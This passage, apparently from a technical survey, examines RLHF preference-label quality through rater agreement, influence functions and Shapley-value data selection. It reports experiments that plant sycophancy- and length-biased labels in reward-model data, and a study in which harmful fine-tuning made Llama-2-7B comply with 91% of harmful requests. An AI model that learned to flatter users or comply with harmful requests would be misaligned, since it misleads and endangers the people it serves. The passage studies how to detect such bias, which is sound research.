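| Unanimous only | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All labels | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label per pair | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

When tested on unanimous labels, the pairwise model scored 0.37 points higher after training on unanimous labels than after training on random ones, while the pointwise model scored 0.10 points lower. When tested on random labels, both models scored lower after training on unanimous labels, the pairwise model by 0.10 points and the pointwise model by 1.16. Nie and colleagues give no error bars for these results, but the results offer no reason to pay three raters for every training pair.

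Agreement may still have been informative. The unanimous training set was smaller because it left out every split pair, and the accuracies suggest roughly how much smaller. A model that scores 71% on unanimous pairs and 50% on split ones will score about 60% overall if half the pairs are unanimous. So perhaps half as many pairs, with cleaner labels, worked as well as the full noisy set, which would make each unanimous pair more useful on average. The unanimous labels were also far more expensive, because the buyer paid for three labels on every pair and then discarded the split ones.

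Rater agreement mattered much more in the test set than in the training set. Training improved the pointwise model by about four points on unanimous test labels but by no more than 1.2 points on random ones, and in one case its measured accuracy fell slightly. A developer with only one label per test pair might have concluded that training had no effect. Money for extra raters is therefore better spent on the test set than on the training set, although keeping only unanimous pairs leaves out those where minority views would count. Nie and colleagues add that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

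An older simulation helps explain why the noisy labels did so well. Reidsma and Carletta built artificial datasets in which they knew the true label of every item, corrupted the labels until two simulated coders reached a chosen kappa, and trained a small neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even when kappa was very low. It scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the corrupted labels.

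When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same fault, so the measured accuracy was higher than the true accuracy. For weak patterns, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. Either a low or a high kappa can therefore be misleading, because the harm from labeling errors depends on whether they follow a pattern that a model can learn.

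Working conditions could cause this kind of pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to favour answers that validate and soothe. Suppose 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and the stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer. The overall share of labels favouring that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions measures the shift more precisely but doesn't remove it.

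If raters would otherwise split evenly on a pair, a shift of three percentage points toward the soothing answer adds 0.12 to the gap between the two rewards. With the penalty constant β at 0.1, that would raise the ideal policy's odds of giving the soothing answer about 3.3-fold. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also shift together. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. All of this remains a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and the paper describes an audit for detecting the effect in preference labels but has not yet detected it.

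Other results give more support to using agreement as a guide. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates how reliable each MultiPref rater is and drops inconsistent labels before training. The full method gave the best-aligned models, and removing the reliability step weakened the gains. Estimating each rater's reliability requires less new labelling than demanding unanimity, since it can use labels the developer already has. But if the method infers reliability from agreement, it too will miss any bias the raters share.

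*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict each rater's individual judgments. The models were more accurate for raters who agreed more with others. This should worry anyone who cares about faithfulness, because the models were least accurate for people with unpopular opinions, and the number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference.

### Disagreement as information about people

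Many researchers reject the assumption that a dissenting label is an error, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise the main papers. Sap and colleagues showed that raters' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. Plank argued that variation in human labels is often informative. Davani and colleagues found that models which keep raters' perspectives separate can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", which preserves dissenting views that a majority vote would erase.

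The fullest evidence on preference labels is in *Diverging Preferences*. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs to work out why. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of each, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and it is hard to call preferring either answer a mistake.

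Taking a majority vote before training hides such divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on majority labels from MultiPref. It gave its favoured answer a 79% chance of winning where raters agreed, and still gave it 66% where most raters had called a tie. Training on every individual label made the model less overconfident, lowering the figures to 67% and 58%, but neither version reliably separated divisive pairs from clear ones. A reward model that predicts a spread of rewards for each answer separated them better.

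This supports a version of the fidelity view in which the target is the whole distribution of preferences, so an honest minority label is as good as a majority one. Agreement then can't measure the quality of an individual label, because honest minority labels would score low. Some reward models now train directly on the proportion of votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, combines several labels per pair into a "soft" label such as 0.7.

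Which raters make up the distribution also matters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared MultiPref's two groups of raters, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts, on the 2,885 pairs where the two raters within each group agreed with each other. The groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Filtering either group's labels for unanimity would have kept all of these pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

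Yet both groups ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order. Jha suspects that the choice of raters affects reward models more than it affects rankings, because reward models train on individual labels, but didn't test this. The CharacterFlywheel results suggest that a reward model averages out some disagreement as well. It would average out scattered differences more easily than a consistent one, such as experts always preferring more technical answers.

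Ghafouri and colleagues argue that we should ask whether a rater had a preference to report before asking whether their dissent is noise or information. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Among prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

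This kind of instability also undermines the explanations of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, which Zhang and colleagues inferred from the text of the answers. Two people might pick different necklace answers because one likes detail and the other doesn't, or because both are indifferent and would each choose differently tomorrow. Only the first case is a reason to build a model that serves two groups. Interviews can help tell these cases apart. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* used interviews with its expert raters to distinguish measurement error from real differences in professional approach.

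Filtering out inconsistent raters can shift the labels, though. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias that inconsistent raters introduce, but part of it may come from how inconsistency is measured. A rater who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can't show the 15-point gap that counts as an inconsistency, so the filter would tend to keep people who find everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

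Finding out would require repeated judgments by the same people and a record of who gave each label, and few datasets have both. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because more widely used ones lack repeated items. Jha had to abandon a comparison on HelpSteer2 because the version he examined contained only combined scores, so he could not trace a rating to a rater.

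## Whether a label's effect can be estimated without retraining: influence functions

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each label doesn't require repeated judgments or a record of who gave the label, but it takes 15,001 training runs for 15,000 labels. Influence functions, developed in robust statistics in the 1970s, estimate all of these effects from a single trained model.

### From removing a label to a formula

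Let L be the average loss over N training labels, θ the model's parameters, and F the loss on the reference set, where lower is better. Removing label k means cutting its weight in the average from 1/N to zero. The derivation starts with a much smaller change. Give the label a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L + εℓ_k, where ℓ_k is the label's own loss. At the minimum the slope is zero:

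∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ_k(θ) = 0

Differentiating this equation at ε = 0 shows how the best parameters move as the weight changes:

H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ_k = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_k

H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of L. Full removal corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the parameters shift by about H⁻¹∇ℓ_k / N. Multiplying that shift by the slope of the reference loss gives the predicted rise in reference loss when the label is gone:

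influence score = (1/N) × ∇F · H⁻¹∇ℓ_k

The label gradient, ∇ℓ_k, is the direction that raises the label's own loss fastest, which is roughly the direction the parameters move without the label. The inverse Hessian adjusts this shift for how tightly the rest of the data constrains each direction, so the parameters move little where the loss curves steeply and far where it is flat. The reference gradient, ∇F, then determines whether the shift lowers or raises the reference loss.

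In all results below, a positive score means that removing the label raises the reference loss, so the label was helpful. A positive score marks a harmful label in Min and colleagues but a beneficial one in Zhang and colleagues. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces one source of the confusion to the paper that brought influence functions to deep learning, which reported the effect of adding weight to an example rather than removing it.

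The formula works very well on a model with one parameter. Take 100 labels on one kind of pair, 70 for answer A and 30 for answer B, and let the reward gap be the only thing the model learns. Training puts the predicted chance of A at 70%. Suppose 80% of the reference labels are for A. The reference gradient is then 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, the Hessian is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the gradient of a label for B is 0.70. Its score is

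(1/100) × (−0.10) × 0.70 / 0.21 = −0.0033

Retraining on the other 99 labels does lower the reference loss by 0.0033. If 70% of the reference labels were for A, every training label would score zero. If only 60% were for A, the labels for B would be the helpful ones.

### Which preference labels get large scores

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the label gradient is

∇ℓ = −(1 − p) × ∇(r_chosen − r_rejected)

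where p is the probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice. The factor 1 − p is the strength of the label's push on the reward gap, which is largest when the label surprises the model.

The reference gradient has the same structure, so the reference pairs that the model ranks wrongly, or only just correctly, contribute most to it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this form to study how language models learn grammar, with a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in place of the two answers. Dai, Zhou and colleagues chose this loss partly because it gives more weight to weak preferences, which a change in the training data is more likely to affect.

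A label scores as very harmful when the model gives it a low probability and training on it would also worsen the model's predictions on the reference set. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), which applies the method to reward-model data, describes the labels most likely to do damage in much the same way.

Influence functions will miss some wrong labels, because if training lasts long enough for the model to memorise a mistake, p approaches 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes. Sindlinger and colleagues divide each gradient by its length so that a few outliers don't dominate the ranking. With preference labels, this would cancel the factor 1 − p, leaving the direction of a label's effect on the model but not how low the label's probability was under the model.

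### Making the computation affordable

A Hessian for an 8-billion-parameter model would have 64 billion billion entries. To shrink it, Min and colleagues freeze the original model and train only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to its layers, with 42 million parameters in total. The Hessian would still have about 1.8 million billion entries, so they use DataInf, a method that never builds it.

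DataInf approximates the Hessian from the label gradients themselves. Each label contributes vvᵀ, where v is its gradient, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal that makes inversion possible. The inverse of one such term has a simple exact formula, so DataInf inverts the terms separately and averages the results over the n labels:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) × the sum over labels of (I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv))

Here I is the identity matrix. Computing a score now takes only dot products between gradients. The score has some error, because the average of several inverses is not the inverse of the average. For the numbers 1 and 4, the average of the inverses is 0.625 and the inverse of the average is 0.4. Min and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on this error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. They could not measure the actual error, because exact influence takes too much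 computation for a model this size.

Storage is the next obstacle, since one gradient takes 160 MB and 100,000 labels would need 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues shuffle each gradient's 42 million entries, randomly flip their signs, and sum them within 65,536 equal bins. The random signs make unrelated entries in the same bin cancel out on average, so dot products between compressed gradients stay close to the originals. Each gradient shrinks to 256 KB and the whole set to 24.4 GB. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, and scoring then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected biased labels about equally well. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses further, to one bit per number.

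The shortcut that needs the least compute replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the label gradient and the reference gradient. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* reports that, on reward-model data, this shortcut was better at finding helpful labels and possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

The more elaborate methods may be doing something similar in practice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that a model fine-tuned with adapters has a Hessian with few significant directions, and that once λ is added, the inverse is close to a multiple of the identity. Hessian-based and Hessian-free scores performed similarly in many of their tests.

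### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether the scores could find labels they had deliberately corrupted. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public set of human preference labels on chatbot conversations. In one version, they reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer won. In the other, they reversed 4.17% so that the more sycophantic answer won, judging sycophancy by ratings from two language models. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each version for four passes, then computed each label's influence on the matching reference set, in which the chosen answers were short for the length test and unflattering for the sycophancy test.

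Detection was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly picked reversed label is scored as more harmful than a randomly picked untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Methods based on the reward model's uncertainty, or on how far a pair's internal representation was from those of the reference pairs, scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

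An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false positives. To catch 80% of the length reversals, the detector also has to flag 34% of the untouched labels. Only one in seven of the roughly 5,500 labels it flags is a reversal. For sycophancy, the share is about one in sixteen. Some of the untouched labels were probably already biased, so these figures somewhat understate the detector's accuracy.

The comparison also omits the simplest length detector, a rule that flags every label whose chosen answer is the longer one. By construction, this rule would catch every reversed label. In the held-out part of Anthropic-HH, 57% of chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones. If the training pairs are similar, the rule would also flag about 60% of the untouched labels, for an AUC of about 0.70. Influence scores do better than that, but they beat this rule by much less than they beat the published baselines.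 Sycophancy has no such easy rule, so the lower AUC there may be the more impressive result.

As another baseline, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given three worked examples and asked to pick the more helpful answer in each pair. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length reversals than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the leads were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help, whereas influence scores worked well with a reference set of only 50 to 100 pairs. Both models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the comparison is a poor guide to whether a developer should use influence scores or a language model today.

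Min and colleagues also scored the original, unaltered labels, because artificial corruption is easier to find than the problems in real labels. Four people then judged the 100 labels that looked most harmful and 100 random ones.

| Reference set | Labels checked | Original label judged wrong | Judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chosen answers | 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Short chosen answers | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
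| Unflattering chosen answers | 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Unflattering chosen answers | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Two of the four judges co-wrote the paper. The team shuffled the answers and hid the original labels, but those two knew what sort of bias the method was meant to find, and a rambling answer is easy to spot without its label. A label counted as "wrong" if the judges preferred the other answer, which, as with any disagreement between raters, isn't always a mistake. Still, the gap of 47 to 13 is too large to be chance, so the scores do find labels that a second group of people would dispute.

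Min and colleagues also reversed the labels that looked most harmful and retrained. In the length experiment, reversing 9.84% of the labels mainly made the model favour shorter answers. Reward accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on held-out pairs with a shorter chosen answer, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs with a longer one. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, went from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing and the same as a model trained on the original labels.

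The sycophancy experiment had a better result: the same calculation gives a rise in accuracy from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% with the original labels. In both experiments, however, accuracy improved on the same reference pairs that were used to compute the scores, so some improvement was to be expected.

### Guiding a labeller

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores to correct a labeller's judgment rather than individual labels. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the two simulated labellers each preferred the answer with the higher weighted sum of these ratings. "Alice", the expert, gave correctness the most weight and penalised verbosity. "Bob", the non-expert, used one of five other sets of weights, all of which rewarded verbosity. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice 432. On average, 73% of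 Bob's labels matched what Alice would have chosen.

The team trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each label by its influence on how well the model fit Alice's labels. They split Bob's labels at the median score into a more helpful and a less helpful half. They then trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the halves using the differences in the four ratings, and took its weights as Bob's new weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, to about 89%. The distance-based methods made Bob's labeling worse. As few as 50 of Alice's labels were enough for a good result.

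The large gain in faithfulness to the expert raised the trained model's reward accuracy on Alice's labels by only 2.2 points, even though Bob's errors followed a consistent pattern that a model could learn.

The experiment is much simpler than a real training programme, since Alice and Bob agree on how correct or verbose every answer is, and Bob adopts new weights instantly and perfectly. If Bob could rate Alice's 432 pairs on the four qualities, it might also be easier to fit the weights directly to her choices, without a reward model or influence scores. Min and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Bob can't see the ratings for those pairs. Influence scores would be more useful where nobody can list the qualities the expert cares about, but then they could only point Bob to particular labels to reconsider.

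### Checking the scores against retraining

A score can detect planted errors without equaling the leave-one-out effect. To test the score directly, researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain without each one, and check whether the summed scores of the removed items predict the change in loss. They usually report the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

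Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran this test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 400 retrained copies.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the entire training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Approximates this in a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final model and a layer-by-layer Hessian | 0.257 |
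| TrackStar | Uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Only EK-FAC and TrackStar are influence functions in the sense derived above, and they did badly. EK-FAC also did badly on a larger model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B with adapters and removed random 1% subsets of the training data. Their own method reached a correlation of 0.97, while EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had already scaled EK-FAC up to models of 52 billion parameters.

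MAGIC calculates how the final loss changes with each training example's weight, without using the Hessian of the final model. Training is a long series of small updates, and each update depends on the examples' weights. MAGIC starts from the final loss, applies the chain rule backwards through every update, and adds up each example's contribution. The result is the exact derivative for that training run, whether or not the run reached a minimum. The method requires a training procedure in which small changes in weight have smooth effects, so developers may need to modify their usual procedure.

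For each quantity of interest, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is a lot of compute for someone who wants to explain a thousand separate outputs, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to handle many at once. But the average loss over a reference set is a single quantity, so a developer could in principle score every preference label against it using the compute of a few training runs.

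None of these retraining tests used a reward model, so the accuracy of DataInf scores on preference labels is unknown. The results for GPT-2 and Gemma-2B give little reason to trust the exact value of any one score.

A method that poorly predicts the effect of removing random subsets may still find important groups, because random subsets mix helpful and harmful items and differ little from one another. Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 sentences, 2.5% of the training text, that most supported a given grammatical rule without being direct examples of it. They removed these sentences and retrained a 67-million-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy on that rule fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger than with random removal in all 15 areas of grammar and for all five starting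 models. Accuracy on the other rules hardly changed. Unlike Min and colleagues, they tested on sentence pairs they had not used for scoring.

The examples with the highest influence scores aren't always the ones a person would expect. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. On average the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but many didn't contain the construction or fact. So a developer who finds a preference label with a very low score can't assume that the rater made the mistake the reference set was built to catch.

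The most negative results come from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then tried to identify which training examples led to its harmful answers. The example DataInf ranked highest was harmful only 7% of the time. When they ranked examples by comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, the top example was harmful 98% of the time.

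Min and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with influence scores performing much better than representation-based methods. The difference is probably due to the task. A harmful instruction looks unlike a harmless one, so representation-based methods can easily find it by comparing content. Reversing a preference label leaves the wording of both answers unchanged, but it changes the direction in which the example pushes the reward model, and a gradient captures that direction.

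Li and colleagues also argue that influence functions measure the wrong thing, since a change in parameters need not change behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama-2-7B's parameters equally far, but the model complied with 91% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning and 0.5% after harmless fine-tuning. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the reference gradient. The score therefore depends on the shift's direction as well as its size, and two shifts of the same size can easily have very different scores.

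### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. Their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions, in which the Hessian has no usable inverse, and developers usually stop training before the loss settles. Adding λ to the diagonal makes the inversion possible but changes what the score estimates. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), which summarises earlier work by Bae and colleagues, practical influence scores track a "proximal" response, which is roughly how the current model would shift if the label lost some weight while a penalty kept the model near its current state. This may be useful to know, but it differs from the effect of removing the label and retraining.

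Two training runs on identical labels also produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Suppose a training set of 15,000 labels has the same 70–30 split as the example above. Removing one label for B would lower the reference loss by about 0.00002. If the loss varied from run to run with a standard deviation of just 0.002, a developer would need about 65,000 runs with the label and as many without it to distinguish the label's effect from this random variation. Because that many runs is impractical, researchers check scores by removing groups of labels.

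Ilyas and Engstrom deal with the problem by fixing all the random choices, so their scores describe a label's effect on one specific model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution and ask how an example changes it. In one small experiment, removing a data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. An ordinary influence score would make that point look unimportant. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a very long training run, even when the loss isn't bowl-shaped. This gives the formula some justification in deep learning, although the low correlations above suggest that real training runs are often far from those conditions.

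The remaining assumption, that changes are small and add up, can fail even in the one-parameter model. Removing all 30 labels for B would make the reward gap and the reference loss grow without limit, but the labels' scores of −0.0033 each add up to a predicted drop of 0.10 in that loss. Removing about 12 is best, because it brings the model's prediction close to the 80% in the reference set. After 21 removals, the model is worse than it was at the start. MAGIC has a milder form of this weakness, since its accuracy declines as the share of removed data rises from 1% to 20%.

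Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by including the curvature of the reference loss. To the summed scores of a group S they add

(1/2N²) × uᵀH_F u

where u is the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ over the group and H_F is the Hessian of the reference loss. For 15 of the labels for B, the plain sum predicts that removal will lower the loss by 0.050. The corrected estimate is 0.024, which matches the result of retraining. On six small models, Heo and colleagues' correction brought the estimates closer to actual retraining every time, raising the correlation by up to 0.67.

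The added term captures how labels interact. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples with the same label partly duplicate each other, while two similar examples with opposite labels have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The proof also covers a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features, because such a model is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. For example, if nine raters favour the shorter of two near-identical answers, a tenth who agrees adds little, while a tenth who disagrees keeps the reward gap from growing too large.

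Ignoring these interactions when selecting examples can hurt a large model's performance. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. With random examples, the model averaged 63.0 across seven tasks. With the examples that had the highest individual influence scores, it averaged 57.3, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 46.8 to 19.4. When the selection method included the interaction term, the average rose to 66.9. The examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble each other, so a developer who buys them all pays for redundant data.

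## Whether credit can be divided among labels: Shapley values

Even perfectly measured leave-one-out effects can understate the value of redundant labels. Suppose two raters give the same verdict on the same pair, and either label alone would raise the reward model's reward accuracy from 60% to 70%. Removing one label changes nothing while the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. A developer who deleted every label with zero effect would delete both, and accuracy would fall back to 60%.

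Leave-one-out effects can also add up to more than the labels' combined effect. If the model needs both labels to learn the distinction, removing either one lowers the score by ten points, and so does removing both, but the two separate effects total 20. Influence scores have the same two faults.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players who took part. To apply it to training data, treat each label as a player and let v(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set of labels S. (Papers call v the utility function.) Put the labels in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in performance when it joins. A label's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

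φ_i = the sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of labels and |S| is the number of labels in S. The fraction is the chance that exactly the labels in S come before label i in a random order.

With the two duplicates, whichever label is added first is credited with ten points and the other with none, so each averages five over the two possible orders, which is its Shapley value. If the model improves only with both labels, the one added second is credited with the ten points, and each again averages five.

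Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. The labels' values add up to the total gain from training on all of them. Two labels that would contribute equally to every set get equal values. A label that never changes performance gets zero. If performance is the sum of two measures, such as the number of correct rankings in each half of a reference set, a label's value is the sum of its values on the two measures.

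The Shapley value is one of the semivalues, a family of scores that average a label's contributions to sets of other labels, with weights that depend on the size of the set. The other semivalues don't generally add up to the total gain. The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, so with 15,000 labels, 1% of the weight falls on sets of fewer than 150. Data Banzhaf gives every set the same weight, and since most sets contain about half the labels, nearly all the weight falls on sets of 7,300 to 7,700. Beta Shapley has two parameters that shift the weight toward small or large sets. The leave-one-out effect puts all its weight on the largest set, which contains all the other labels.

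### Equal values, unequal sets

A common way to select data is to keep the items with the highest Shapley values. Some studies found this much better than random selection, and others found it no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain the inconsistency with an example of three suppliers. The reference set contains equal parts of three kinds of data, A, B and C, and performance is the share of that set that the model gets right. In case 1, each supplier has a different kind of data. In case 2, suppliers 1 and 2 both have kinds A and B, and supplier 3 has kind C.

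| Suppliers used | Performance in case 1 | Performance in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every supplier has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In case 2, supplier 1 adds 2/3 if it comes before supplier 2 and nothing if it comes after, which averages to 1/3. Supplier 3 adds 1/3 wherever it comes. If a developer can afford only two suppliers, any two will do in case 1, but in case 2 buying from suppliers 1 and 2 wastes half the money. The developer can't tell from the Shapley values which case applies, because they are identical in both.

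Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a procedure uses only the Shapley values to decide whether one set of data is worse than another, its worst-case chance of being right when the set is worse, plus its worst-case chance of being right when it isn't, can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The limit exists because many different patterns of performance produce the same Shapley values. With 20 labels, there are more than a million possible training sets, each with its own performance, but only 20 Shapley values. The result also covers Data Banzhaf and the leave-one-out effect.

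The theorem is less damaging than it may sound. It allows for every conceivable pattern of performance, including patterns that no learning algorithm would produce. It also assumes that the developer keeps only the final values, but calculating them usually involves training on many subsets. In the example, those results would show directly that suppliers 1 and 3 make a better pair than 1 and 2. Some simple models are an exception because a formula gives the values without any retraining.

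### When the highest values are the right choice

Shapley values do select well when each item is either clean or bad and replacing a bad item with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. Wang and colleagues prove that keeping the highest-valued items is then optimal if the developer keeps exactly as many items as there are clean ones. The highest-valued items are the best choice however many the developer keeps if each item has a fixed weight, and performance depends only on the total weight of the kept items and never falls as that total rises.

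Their experiments fit this account. They trained simple classifiers, estimated Shapley values from 40,000 training subsets, and compared the selected sets with 50,000 random sets of each size. On clean data, the selected sets were about as good as the average random set and much worse than the best one. When they flipped a large share of the labels, the selected sets matched or beat the best random set. They measured performance on the same examples they used to calculate the values, so the results somewhat overstate how good the selected sets are.

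Labels from someone clicking at random probably come close to meeting the condition for bad data, but honest minority labels do not. In the earlier example with 70 labels for answer A and 30 for answer B, replacing labels for B with labels for A helps only until the proportions match those in the reference set. Neither kind of label is always better, so no fixed ranking of individual labels can produce the right mixture.

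### Keeping a separate value for each reference example

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reply that the problem is reducing each item to one number. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each training item on each reference example. This takes almost no extra computation, because accuracy is already an average over those examples.

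In Wang and colleagues' example, the separate values show the difference between the two cases. In case 1, each supplier has a value of 1 on one kind of data and 0 on the others. In case 2, suppliers 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 on kind A and 1/2 on kind B, while supplier 3 has a value of 1 on kind C. Each supplier's overall value is the average of its separate values, which is 1/3 in both cases.

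Adding up the separate values would give the ordinary Shapley value again, so NASH combines them with a curve that has diminishing returns. It looks for the set M that maximises

the sum over reference examples of −exp(−λ × the total value of M's items on that example)

where λ controls how quickly the returns diminish. Take λ = 5 and one example of each kind. In case 2, suppliers 1 and 2 have total values of 1, 1 and 0 on the three kinds, for a score of −1.01. Suppliers 1 and 3 have totals of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for a score of −0.17, so NASH correctly prefers them. In case 1 both pairs score −1.01, which is also correct, since they are equally good. With many items, NASH builds the set greedily, adding whichever item raises the score most at each step.

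The theoretical support for NASH assumes that a training item either never spoils the model's answer on a given reference example or never corrects it. If so, the total Shapley value of a training set on that example predicts, with high probability, whether the model will get it right. In one dataset, only about one contribution in 4,000 violated this assumption for the median training item. However, some of this apparent consistency arises because most items leave most predictions unchanged.

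Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small classification and regression datasets and on two fine-tuned language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. In the main experiments, NASH did better than random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. This held even on data without added errors, where Data Shapley was sometimes worse than random. When they flipped some labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but NASH still did better. These scores are accuracies on the validation examples that guided the selection, so the advantage on new examples could be smaller.

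None of these experiments used preference labels, although NASH could count a correctly ranked reference pair as a correct prediction. NASH might also keep some minority labels in the selection. Suppose 70 reference labels favour A and 30 favour B on the same kind of pair. A training label for A has a positive value on each of the 70 and an equally large negative value on each of the 30. Ordinary Shapley values on reward accuracy would favour selecting only labels for A. Under NASH, each additional label for A helps less with the 70 and hurts more with the 30, so a label for B eventually becomes the better choice.

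### Valuing nine sources of preference labels

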